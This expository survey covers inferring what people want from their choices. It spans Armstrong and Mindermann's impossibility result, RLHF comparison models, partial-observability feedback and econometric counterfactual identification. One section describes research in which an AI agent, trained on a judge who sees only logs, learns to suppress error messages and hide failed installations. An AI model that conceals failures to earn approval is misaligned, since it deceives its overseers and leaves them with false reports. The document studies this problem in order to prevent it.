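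Watching the person in more environments helped when the analyst knew how the person plans. It doesn't solve this problem, because the analyst must now also use each new observation to infer how the person plans.

A person who maximises a reward R behaves exactly like one who minimises −R in every environment, so no experiment on their behaviour can distinguish them. Suppose one student wants a prize and does what she thinks will get it, while another hates the prize but always does what serves her worst. Both will study more if the school guarantees the prize to everyone who studies, and more again if it doubles the prize.

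### Do simpler explanations help?

Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem, even though a planner that always defeats its owner's purposes seems needlessly complicated. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each additional bit.

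They construct three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces the observed actions whatever she wants.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does in each state and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

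All three predict her behaviour perfectly and are useless as accounts of what she wants. They are also about as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Take the shortest program that produces any pair that fits the behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The program now produces the policy.
3. Add a few more instructions that turn the policy into one of the three degenerate pairs.

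Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most a constant c, the length of the added instructions. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns any pair into its opposite, and doing so again turns it back. The true pair and its opposite therefore differ in length by at most c, and either could be the shorter.

Other measures of simplicity work little better. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the first degenerate pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the other two. Even if the planner and the reward had to be equally complex, a new degenerate pair could match the first pair in some states and the second in others. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting the program's running time doesn't help.

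### How strong is the argument?

The first theorem is correct, but it allows planners that few people would attribute to anyone. Suppose instead that the person maximises her expected reward and has correct beliefs. Unless she doesn't care what she does, the opposite reward is then impossible, because no policy can be both the best and the worst. The third degenerate pair is also impossible, since its planner minimises reward. The first pair remains possible only because every action is equally good for someone who wants nothing, and the logit model rules it out if she chooses some actions more often than others.

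The second degenerate pair is still possible, because someone rewarded for doing exactly what she does is rational to do it, whatever her beliefs and however patient she is. Excluding this pair requires restricting the reward, for example by assuming that it depends on income and not on the action. But if rewards depend only on the state and beliefs are unrestricted, opposite preferences can again justify the same policy, as in the case of the hostile gardener.

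The simplicity result has a weakness, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language could be designed in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the added instructions are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". The size of the constant c also matters. If c were 20 bits, two pairs of "comparable" complexity could differ in prior probability by a factor of about a million, and the difference might favour either the true pair or its opposite.

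They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answers. Their argument is informal. A true account of someone's wants and biases has to specify how far each of her choices falls short of her interests, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. People's judgements about this also vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Finally, people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour.

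These points show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the behaviour it explains, which is itself very complex. The shortest program that reproduces human behaviour might work by simulating a person with particular wants who plans imperfectly, in which case the true pair would be about as short as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity would not favour the true pair over the degenerate ones, and the true pair would still have an opposite of similar length, so the result about opposites is more secure than the conjecture.

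NIPS (2018) published the referees' reports on the paper. One referee noted that the regret bound was already in the work of Everitt and colleagues, which the paper credits. The same referee objected that the submitted version assumed without justification that the true pair is complex, and that its constant could be very large. The authors' reply persuaded the referee on the first objection. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims without any human data, and noted that existing methods perform well without guaranteeing that they find the true reward. The last point is a fair defence of methods meant to reproduce skilled behaviour, but not of those meant to discover what someone wants.

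### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. These assumptions can't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem also applies to people, yet people routinely judge what others want and often agree. They infer that people must share such assumptions.

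Armstrong and Mindermann give an everyday example of this ambiguity. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his manner that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but each explains her call when combined with a sensible way of forming beliefs. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help tell them apart, assuming she then acts on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how she reaches her decision. If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could check whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would first have to know what the program's variables stand for. For a human Alice,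 that means interpreting her brain.

Each of the four approaches relies on assumptions that rule out the opposite reward and limit what the agent may believe.

| Approach | What rules out the opposite reward | What limits beliefs and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Agents are more likely to choose what they value more | A prior over a few uncertain facts and one kind of impatience |
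| Herman and colleagues | The same | In the experiments, beliefs equal the true probabilities |
| Reddy and colleagues | The researchers know the goals on the training tasks | Beliefs stay the same on new tasks, and may have to resemble the real controls |
| Shah and colleagues | Known rewards on some tasks, or a planner that starts near the optimum | The person plans in the same way in similar environments |

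The assumption that goals are known is the easiest of these to defend, because researchers can tell people what to aim for and pay them for succeeding. Applying the result to tasks where people pursue their own goals is harder. Someone who misjudges a lunar lander may judge her own car accurately, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

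## Asking people to compare sequences instead of watching them act

Most of the methods so far infer what people want from their actions, which also depend on what they expect those actions to lead to. Another approach is to show a person two short sequences of states and actions and ask which is better. She can see where each action led, so she doesn't have to predict it. Her beliefs matter only if she also cares about what would happen after the sequences end.

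Developers already use such comparisons to train chatbots like ChatGPT. They infer a reward function from people's comparisons and train a system to maximise it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue that comparisons can reveal a person's goals even if her beliefs are wrong, provided the analyst has the right model of how she compares sequences.

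### Three ways to score a sequence

Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the grid is a row of six cells, and the treasure in cell 6 is worth 10. Each move subtracts 1 from the total. The robot starts in cell 2. In sequence A it moves one cell left, to cell 1, and in sequence B it moves two cells right, to cell 4. Someone who knows that the row ends at cell 1 will probably prefer B, but someone who thinks the row wraps around, so that a robot moving left from cell 1 reappears in cell 6, will probably prefer A.

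Each model of comparison gives both sequences a score and puts the difference into the logit formula. The models differ in what they count:

- **Summed reward** is the total of the rewards within the sequence. Christiano and colleagues used this score.
- **Summed advantage** is the total of the advantages of the actions. An action's advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues proposed this model in terms of regret, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.
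- **Summed reward plus final value** adds V(s) for the last state, the judge's own estimate of the reward still to come. Marklund and Van Roy favour this score and call it the bootstrapped return.

| Score | Judge who thinks the row wraps: A, B | Judge who knows it doesn't: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |
| Summed advantage | 0, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Summed reward plus final value | 8, 6 | 4, 6 |

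Under the summed-reward model, both judges favour A because it is shorter, which is hard to believe of the judge who knows about the wall. Under the other two models, each judge favours the sequence that makes sense given her beliefs, and her margin is the same under both. The margins match because, when the result of each action is certain, the advantages in a sequence add up to its rewards plus the value of its final state minus the value of its starting state. Both sequences start in cell 2, so the starting value cancels when they are compared.

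These two models still lead an analyst to different conclusions about what the judge wants. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks the row wraps. She then thinks moving left is the best action in cell 1, with an advantage of zero. An analyst using the advantage model looks for rewards that would produce her advantages in the real environment, where that move only pushes the robot against a wall. Those rewards must make pushing against the wall the best action in cell 1. One reward function that fits gives 0 for pushing and −2 for turning back towards the treasure. A robot trained on it would go from cell 2 to the wall and push forever.

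In the final-value model, the analyst estimates r and V separately and doesn't require V to be correct. Suppose the judge compares a robot that moves to cell 1 and stops with one that moves to cell 1 and then pushes once against the wall. Both end in cell 1, so the final values cancel, and she prefers the first by 1 point whatever she expects to happen next. The analyst correctly infers that a push costs 1. Her mistaken belief affects only the estimated value of cell 1, which the analyst can ignore. (Under the advantage model she would be indifferent between these two sequences, so this comparison could also help show which model describes people better.)

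### Two axioms and a theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result from two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the judge's preferences between endless futures, meaning roughly that she prefers the one with the higher expected total reward. The second is that she imagines what happens after each sequence ends, and prefers one sequence to another exactly when she prefers the endless future she imagines following the first. She can be wrong about both the environment and what the robot will do, but in the future she imagines, the starting point must not affect how often the robot visits each state in the long run.

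The theorem is that some pair of functions r and V reproduces all her comparisons, and that in every such pair, r ranks endless futures the same way she does. An analyst who finds any one of these pairs can therefore discard V and train the robot on r.

The proof measures each reward relative to the average reward the judge expects in the long run. V is the expected sum of these differences from the final state onwards. Her beliefs affect the average, but the restriction in the second axiom makes it the same from every starting point. Subtracting it lowers every reward equally and so doesn't change the ranking of endless futures.

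The analyst must still assume that people choose the sequence they prefer more often than not, to rule out the opposite reward. Inferring preferences and beliefs together from actions requires a similar assumption, as well as limits on what the person may believe about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that comparisons may require weaker assumptions because the judge can see whether the robot is achieving her goals.

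### A simulation with two sets of beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people. Both want a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, so the reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both expect each step to bring the robot closer to the corner 90% of the time. But one of them thinks the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she believes that every corner is close to the goal. Both people compare random three-step sequences and choose by the logit formula, using the final-value score.

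The algorithm recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. When the paired sequences ended in different cells, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root mean squared error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. That is a lot of data for 50 unknown numbers (a reward and a value for each cell). An error of 0.1 is also larger than it sounds, because guessing a reward of zero everywhere would give an error of only 0.2.

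Learning was faster when both sequences ended in the same cell, because the final values cancelled, as Knox and colleagues had already noticed. The benefit was greatest when differences in value were large. When one sequence ends in a state worth 6 more than the other's, the judge picks it 99.9% of the time if its rewards are 1 higher and 99.3% if they are 1 lower, a difference so small that it takes many comparisons to detect. When both sequences end in the same state, the figures are 73% and 27%.

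The simulated people choose exactly as the algorithm assumes, so the experiment shows that the fitting procedure works but not that real people compare sequences this way.

The value estimate must also depend on the final state alone, but a real judge may learn from what she watches. Suppose she thinks the row of six cells wraps around until she sees the robot push against the wall and stay in place. Her estimate for cell 1 then drops from 9 to 5. When she compares this sequence with the one in which the robot stops without pushing, the final values no longer cancel, and she prefers stopping by 5 points instead of 1. The analyst would wrongly conclude that a push loses 5 points. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who update their beliefs as they watch.

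Even when the method works, it doesn't recover the judge's beliefs about transitions. A value of 9 for cell 1 suggests that she thinks the treasure is one move away, but it doesn't show which move she thinks would reach it. An engineer who wants a robot to pursue her goals doesn't need to know this, but someone who wants to predict what she would do herself, or to correct her mistake, would need to.

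### If people compare in some other way

Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when the analyst uses the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons would reveal people's goals. The result in the middle row assumes that the analyst knows the true transition probabilities.

| How people compare | Analyst assumes summed reward | Analyst assumes summed advantage | Analyst assumes reward plus final value |
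|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summed advantage | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct |
| Reward plus final value | No | No | Yes |

The final-value model does at least as well as the others in every row of the table. People who ignore the future are a special case in which V is zero everywhere, so the model works for them too. But it fails for people who compare by advantage and have mistaken beliefs. If the judge who thinks the row wraps compares by advantage, she will see nothing wrong with pushing against the wall, and the analyst will treat that judgement as part of the judge's goals.

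*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines the usual assumption that people compare sequences by summed reward, in the case where they actually look ahead. If people compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the inferred reward is exactly the value function V plus a constant. The system then treats states that are useful for reaching a goal as goals in themselves.

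The paper shows how bad this can be with a three-state example. A robot waits in a common state, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20, and returns to the common state. If its chance of leaving the common state is 1% per period, it can earn at most about 0.19 per period on average. The goal is worth 19.8 more than the common state, and the intermediate state is worth 18.6 more because it leads straight to the goal. A robot trained on these values as rewards stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per period, the worst possible result.

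Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in Ibarz and colleagues' (2018) experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb a ladder to reach a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. This suggests that judges look ahead, but it doesn't show whether they compare sequences by advantage or by final value, since both models allow for looking ahead. The difference matters because only the final-value model lets an analyst recover the goals of people with mistaken beliefs.

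### Judges who see only part of what happened

So far the judge has seen everything in both sequences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of what happens. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the judge reads only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the judge can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or failed and hid the failure. Suppose a failure lowers a sequence's value by 5 and hiding it lowers the value by another 1. If developers train the agent as though the judge saw everything, it learns to hide failures unless she thinks a log that doesn't mention the program has more than a five-in-six chance of hiding one.

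A better-informed analyst would take her beliefs into account. Let o be what she observes, G(h) the total reward of a hidden sequence h, and B(h|o) the probability she gives to h after seeing o. She gives each observation the score

Σₕ B(h|o) G(h),

and the difference between two scores goes into the logit formula. Beliefs about the future enter a comparison as a separate term, V, which the analyst can estimate and discard. Beliefs about hidden events instead multiply the rewards, so the analyst again has to factor a product. Lang and colleagues therefore assume that the analyst already knows B.

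Even that may not be enough. A change in the rewards might alter the totals of some hidden sequences in ways that, under the judge's beliefs, average out to zero for everything she might observe. Her comparisons would then stay the same. Lang and colleagues prove that the analyst can recover the totals, up to a constant, exactly when no such change exists.

Their simplest example of failure has three states, a, b and c, of which a and c look the same to the judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rewards are 0 for a, 1 for b and 4 for c, and that she thinks a and c are equally likely when she sees one of them. She values either one at 2, so she prefers it to b by 1 point. Rewards of 4 for a and 0 for c would lead to the same choices, but an agent trained on those rewards would choose a, the worst state under the true rewards.

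In another three-state example, the analyst succeeds because of a difference in timing. A robot is either in the judge's sight or in a back room, where it may be cleaning or idling. She watches for four periods, and the robot is in sight in the first and last. If it is away for one period, she thinks it was idling with probability p. If it is away for two, she thinks it did the same thing in both, with cleaning and idling equally likely. In this example, p is 0.8, the reward for being in sight is zero, and there is no discounting. C is the reward per period of cleaning, and I is the reward per period of idling.

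1. By comparing each absence with a robot that never leaves, the analyst learns what the absence is worth to her. Suppose a one-period absence is worth −0.2 and a two-period absence is worth 2.
2. The one-period absence gives 0.2C + 0.8I = −0.2.
3. The two-period absence gives C + I = 2.
4. The only solution is C = 3 and I = −1.

Like Drèze's method, this works because the probabilities change while the rewards stay fixed. If p were 0.5, both absences would give the same equation and the analyst could recover only the sum of C and I.

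The estimates also depend on the analyst using the right p. If the true p is 0.8 but the analyst uses 0.7, the estimates become 4 and −2. With 0.6, they become 7 and −5. Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals, but their bound gets weaker as the equations become harder to tell apart.

They also tried four versions of their software examples with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. An agent behaved optimally in three of the four versions when its training accounted for those beliefs, and in none when it did not. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons had not determined the reward.

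Nobody could write down a real judge's probability for every hidden sequence, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs using a few features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. The judge's score is the sum of the features she thinks are present, each weighted by how much she likes it. If she never notices a flaw in the code she sees, her scores don't depend on how she values flaws, and a reward function that favours flaws fits the scores as well as one that penalises them.

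Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a flaw can solve this. If that piece otherwise seems the same to her as another, the difference between her scores for the two shows how much she dislikes flaws. The other piece may contain a flaw she missed, as long as the analyst knows she missed it. In general, the analyst can recover her preferences if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believes she has seen.

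The analyst still has to learn what the judge notices from some other source. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate her features and beliefs. The approximation could contain more features than she uses, as long as it can reproduce her judgements and her feedback still determines the reward. The proposal is theoretical, and they haven't tested it.

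## Predicting behaviour without separating the two

Many pairs of preferences and beliefs fit the same behaviour. If they all imply the same answer to an analyst's question, the analyst doesn't need to know which pair is right.

In the study example, all pairs of q (the believed chance of winning) and R (the value of the prize) that fit the students' choices give the same prediction if the school doubles the prize, but different predictions if it guarantees the prize. The predictions for a doubled prize agree because they depend only on the combination of q and R that the choices reveal.

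It also requires knowing the cost of studying. If the cost c is unknown, we can infer from the choices only that −c + 0.9qR = 0.8. Doubling the prize then gives log-odds of 1.6 + c, so 93% study if the cost is 1 and 97% if it is 2. The effect of a payment worth 1 for studying, win or lose, is easier to predict. The payment adds 1 to the log-odds whatever the cost, the prize and the belief, so 86% study.

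### Which predictions survive when rewards are unknown

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions have this property in general. They call a counterfactual identified if every model that fits the data predicts the same response. They assume that the analyst knows the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks and the transition probabilities, and that the agent's beliefs are correct, so only the rewards are unknown.

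Under their condition, a counterfactual is identified when the predicted behaviour depends on the rewards only through differences in value between simple plans, such as always working and always staying at home. Choices reveal these differences, but not the value of either plan. In the household example, one reward function made staying at home worth 0 at both income levels, another made it worth 1 when income was high, and both fitted the data. For a woman in a low-income household, both make always working worth 9.98 more than always staying at home, because they differ only by reward shaping, which changes the value of every plan from a given state by the same amount.

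The effect of a fixed payment can be predicted without separating preferences from beliefs. Suppose the government gives women a payment worth 1 to them for every year they work, without changing how incomes move. Both reward functions predict that the share working will rise from 70% to 87% in low-income households and from 80% to 92% in high-income ones. The only value the analyst has to know is what the payment is worth to the women.

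Behaviour after a change in the transition probabilities usually can't be predicted this way. If working stopped affecting income, the value of always working would change by an amount that depends on how much the women care about income, which differs between the two reward functions.

Removing an action passes if the remaining actions still lead to the same states with the same probabilities. Multiplying every reward by the same number also passes. But Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the only changes to rewards that pass for all transition probabilities are fixed payments and changes in the overall scale or level of rewards. Any other change to rewards passes only under restrictive conditions, which the analyst can check in the data.

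Behaviour under a percentage subsidy generally can't be predicted this way, although governments and economists often consider such subsidies. In one simulation, a firm pays 9 to enter a market and 5.5 in each further period it stays, and receives 10 in scrap value when it leaves. An analyst who knows only the firm's choices and operating profits can't recover all three numbers, and usually sets one of them to zero. The table shows how this affects predictions for a firm outside the market when demand is low.

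| | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of entry | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value, subsidy of 0.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gain in the firm's value, subsidy of 10% | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

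The two subsidies are the same, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But an analyst who sets the scrap value to zero has to explain why firms enter a market they can't profitably leave, and concludes that entering pays them 0.5. A 10% subsidy then reduces that payment, so it works like a tax.

An analyst who knows more about rewards can predict more. In the same simulation, the analyst can predict the firm's response to a change in how demand moves from period to period, because the analyst already knows the firm's profit at each level of demand. Most economists who simulate more volatile markets also know this, provided they have specified the reward function correctly.

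Kalouptsidi and colleagues also estimated a model of American farmers who decide each year whether to plant crops. They first assumed, as an earlier study had, that switching costs are zero for land left out of crops. They then dropped that assumption and used land prices to measure the value of each state. Both versions imply that a 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by nearly 6% in the long run. For a change resembling a fertiliser tax, which makes it more expensive to replant a field without resting it, the first version predicts 32% more cropland and the second 16% less. The researchers rejected the zero-cost assumption because of the land price evidence, though using prices this way requires its own assumptions about the land market.

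### Comparing plans and measuring gains

Predicting what people will do is not enough to calculate how much better off they will be. If every reward doubled, all the reward functions that fit the observed choices would predict the same behaviour but imply different gains, because the gain depends on the level of rewards, which can't be inferred from choices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues therefore give a second condition for welfare. Fixed payments meet both conditions, as the table illustrates.

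The comparison of simple plans extends to any two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that an analyst can calculate the difference in value between them by replacing the reward with the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities. In the household example, always working then has a value of −2.63 and always staying at home has a value of −12.61. Only the difference is meaningful, and it is again 9.98. An analyst can use the same substitution to predict how people would behave, and how much they would gain or lose, if a website removed an option or a hospital restricted its list of treatments. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that the method generally fails if the discount factor or the transition probabilities change.

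When a prediction isn't identified, the analyst can still report a range. Suppose we know only that staying at home is worth between 0 and 1 more in a high-income household than in a low-income one. Then, if working stopped affecting income, between 51% and 65% of low-income women would work, which is enough to conclude that most would. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops methods for calculating such ranges in large models, including ranges for average welfare. Each mild restriction on the rewards can narrow the range, which shows how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the restrictions.

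### When beliefs are unknown too

All these results take the agent's beliefs as known. If beliefs are unknown and rewards are unrestricted, the observed choices are consistent with any beliefs. An agent whose reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she chooses it doesn't care which state comes next, so this reward fits her choices whatever she believes.

Many predictions that passed now fail, because women's beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the government permanently pays women an amount worth 1 for each year they work while their household income is high. If women in low-income households correctly believe that working raises their chance of a high income by 40 percentage points, the share of them who work rises from 70% to 80% under every reward function that fits the data. But they may instead believe that working makes no difference to income, and like their jobs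 more. The payment then gives them no new reason to work, and the share stays at 70%. If they think working lowers their chance of a high income, the share falls.

Even without separating preferences from beliefs, we can predict the effect of a change that affects only the present. An unexpected, one-off payment worth 1 for working this year adds 1 to the log-odds of working. In low-income households, 86% of women would then work, whatever their preferences and beliefs. Similarly, if one of several options is unavailable for a single day, the logit model predicts that people will choose among the others in the same proportions as before. Both predictions hold only if people see the change as temporary and infer nothing from it about the future. Most of the policies that economists want to evaluate do not meet these conditions.

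The list gets longer if the analyst knows something about rewards, as with the cost of studying. The analyst can also assume that what people know stays the same. *Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2022) studies how agents would behave in a new setting if they had the same information as before, when the analyst can't observe that information. The agents' information could take infinitely many forms, but when the settings are finite, finitely many linear inequalities describe all the behaviour consistent with the data.

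### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

An observer may be unable to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment, even if they know exactly what the agent wants and that it understands its present environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system whose environment changes after training. The system chooses whatever is best according to its internal model of the world. Before the change, the observer knows the system's utility and sees the results of its decisions. The observer also assumes that the system is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it trained.

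In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. The training environment contains five equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | No | Yes |
| 2 | Poor | No | Yes |
| 3 | Poor | Yes | No |
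| 4 | Good | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Poor | No | No |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the system prefers treatment 1. Now suppose it treats patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. The other 60% of patients never had good blood pressure in training, so the system may believe anything about how they will respond.

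1. Treatment 1 cures both types that already had good blood pressure, which is 40% of patients. Depending on the rest, the system may expect it to cure between 40% and 100%.
2. Treatment 0 cures type 4 but not type 1, so the system may expect it to cure between 20% and 80%.
3. At worst for treatment 1, its advantage is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.
4. At worst for treatment 0, its advantage is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

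An observer can rule out a treatment only if the lower bound on the other treatment's advantage is positive. Both lower bounds are negative, so the system might choose either treatment. The data still tighten the bounds, since without any data both would be −1. Bellot and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds are possible. For each treatment, they construct a model of the world that matches everything in training and makes that treatment the better one.

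The problem is that too few patients had good blood pressure in training. If these patients made up a share g of all patients and their recovery rates stayed the same, the worst case for treatment 1 would be 1.5g − 1. If g were above two-thirds, the observer could be sure the system would choose treatment 1. Observing the system in several environments can also tighten the bounds, as long as the system is grounded in all of them.

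Weaker assumptions loosen the bounds. If the system's predictions in training may be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with a recorded recovery at least 90% of the time, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer doesn't know what the system will believe the change is, both bounds fall to −1 and the system's past behaviour doesn't help the observer.

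This is consistent with the theorem that an agent's behaviour across many known goals reveals the transition probabilities. Those probabilities describe the environment before the new drug replaces one of the mechanisms that produced them.

### Judging fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether a system's behaviour reveals its beliefs about the fairness and harm of its decisions. They conclude that these beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour alone, although their theorems allow more to be inferred about harm than about fairness.

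They call a decision fair to people in one group if, according to the system's model, the same people would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. No data show how the same people would have done in another group. If 70% of a group do well under some decision, the system might believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of them would have done well in another group. Subtracting the actual share from the hypothetical one gives a difference between −0.7 and 0.3. This range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never conclude that the system considers its decision unfair, or that it considers the decision nearly fair.

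A treatment harms a patient, in their sense, if the patient would have recovered with the other one. Nobody receives both treatments, but the recovery rates do limit the answer. In the medical example, the system may believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere from none to 40% of patients compared with treatment 0. (The formula printed in the paper appears to bound the share who would recover with either treatment, not the share harmed. The two ranges happen to coincide here.)

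### When prediction is not enough

People often study behaviour to help someone, and an accurate prediction may be of little use for that. Suppose the true chance of winning the prize in the study example is 30%. One student thinks it is 80% and values the prize at 2.5, while another thinks it is 20% and values the prize at 10. Both now study 69% of the time and would respond in the same way to a doubled prize. But studying is actually worth −0.3 to the first student on average, before taste shocks, and 1.7 to the second, so the first studies too much and the second too little. If a teacher told them the true chance, the first would study 42% of the time and the second 85%.

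The welfare results above don't help the teacher, because they assume the agent's beliefs are correct. Both students choose as if studying were worth 0.8. An analyst who used that figure to measure their welfare would count the first student's false hope as a benefit of studying and the second's needless pessimism as a drawback. Rawat and Rust defend estimating preferences on the related ground that a model that only summarises behaviour can't show whether a policy makes people better off. When people may be mistaken, estimating their preferences requires estimating their beliefs as well.

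## Where the approaches disagree and what the evidence shows

Every approach adds an assumption to the observed choices, and researchers disagree about which assumptions to trust. Data can settle only some of these disagreements.

### What a test can catch

A model is over-identified if the data supply more equations than it has unknowns. The analyst can estimate the unknowns from some equations and use the rest to check the model. In the study example, adding a payment of 1 to the prize raised the share of students who study from 69% to about 78%, which implied that they gave themselves a 50% chance of winning. A payment of 2 should therefore raise the share to about 85%. If only 80% study, at least one of the analyst's assumptions is wrong, but the result doesn't show which. Students may value the second unit of money less than the first, or the larger prize may have attracted rivals and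 lowered everyone's chances.

Even if 85% do study, the assumptions may be wrong. Students who value each unit of money at 2 and put their chance at 25% would respond to every payment as the assumptions predict, so the test can't detect that mistake.

Exclusion restrictions have the same limitation. In their work on the discount factor, Abbring and Daljord distinguish two cases in which a restriction is false. In one, no discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data, so the analyst can reject the model. In the other, a wrong discount factor fits perfectly, so the analyst has to defend the restriction on other grounds.

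For example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the gain in next period's value from working is 0.5 higher in one state than in another. If the current reward for working is the same in both states, the log-odds of working differ by 0.45. If the reward is 0.1 lower in the first state, they differ by 0.35. The analyst then calculates a discount factor of 0.7 and has no reason to suspect an error. If the reward is instead 0.1 higher, the analyst calculates 1.1, which is impossible and so reveals the error.

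The result can also depend on very small differences in behaviour. In the earlier example, where 50% of agents took an action in one state and 49% in another, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fitted. If the second figure is 48%, no discount factor fits. Magnac and Thesmar's alternative restriction still allows a discount factor of 0.72 in that case, so data can sometimes reject one restriction but not the other. But with ordinary sample sizes, a difference of one percentage point may be noise.

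### Fang and Wang's claim

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee that the unknowns are identified, and this point was central to a dispute in econometrics. In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang studied women's decisions about mammograms and claimed that exclusion restrictions could identify three features of time preference at once: an ordinary discount factor, a present-bias factor, and the present-bias factor that a woman expects to have in future. The last is a belief about herself. She may put off a mammogram this year because she wrongly expects to be less tempted to delay next year.

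Each log-odds in the data gives one equation and brings one unknown reward, so the three time-preference factors are left over. Each exclusion restriction adds an equation. With four or more, there are more equations than unknowns, and Fang and Wang concluded that almost every data set the model could generate would identify everything. (Their own count of the restrictions was slightly too generous.)

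The proof used a theorem implying that a system with more equations than unknowns has no solution for almost all possible data. Fang and Wang then reasoned that, because the data came from the model, the true values must be a solution and therefore the only one.

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that this last step doesn't follow. "Almost all" allows exceptions that make up a zero share of the possibilities, and every data set the model can generate is one of the exceptions. Abbring and Daljord call the claim void rather than false, because the theorem implies nothing about how many solutions those data sets have.

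In the study example, suppose three classes of students have the same beliefs and values, and each class's choices reveal qR, the product of the believed chance and the prize's value. That gives three equations for two unknowns. The model requires the three numbers to be equal, so almost any three numbers would contradict it. But if all three are 2, infinitely many pairs of q and R still fit. One of Abbring and Daljord's examples has this structure, with three observations that all equal the sum of two unknowns. In their other example, two observations both equal a single unknown, so the data identify it. Fang and Wang's argument applies equally to both examples, so it can't be used to distinguish an identified model from an unidentified one.

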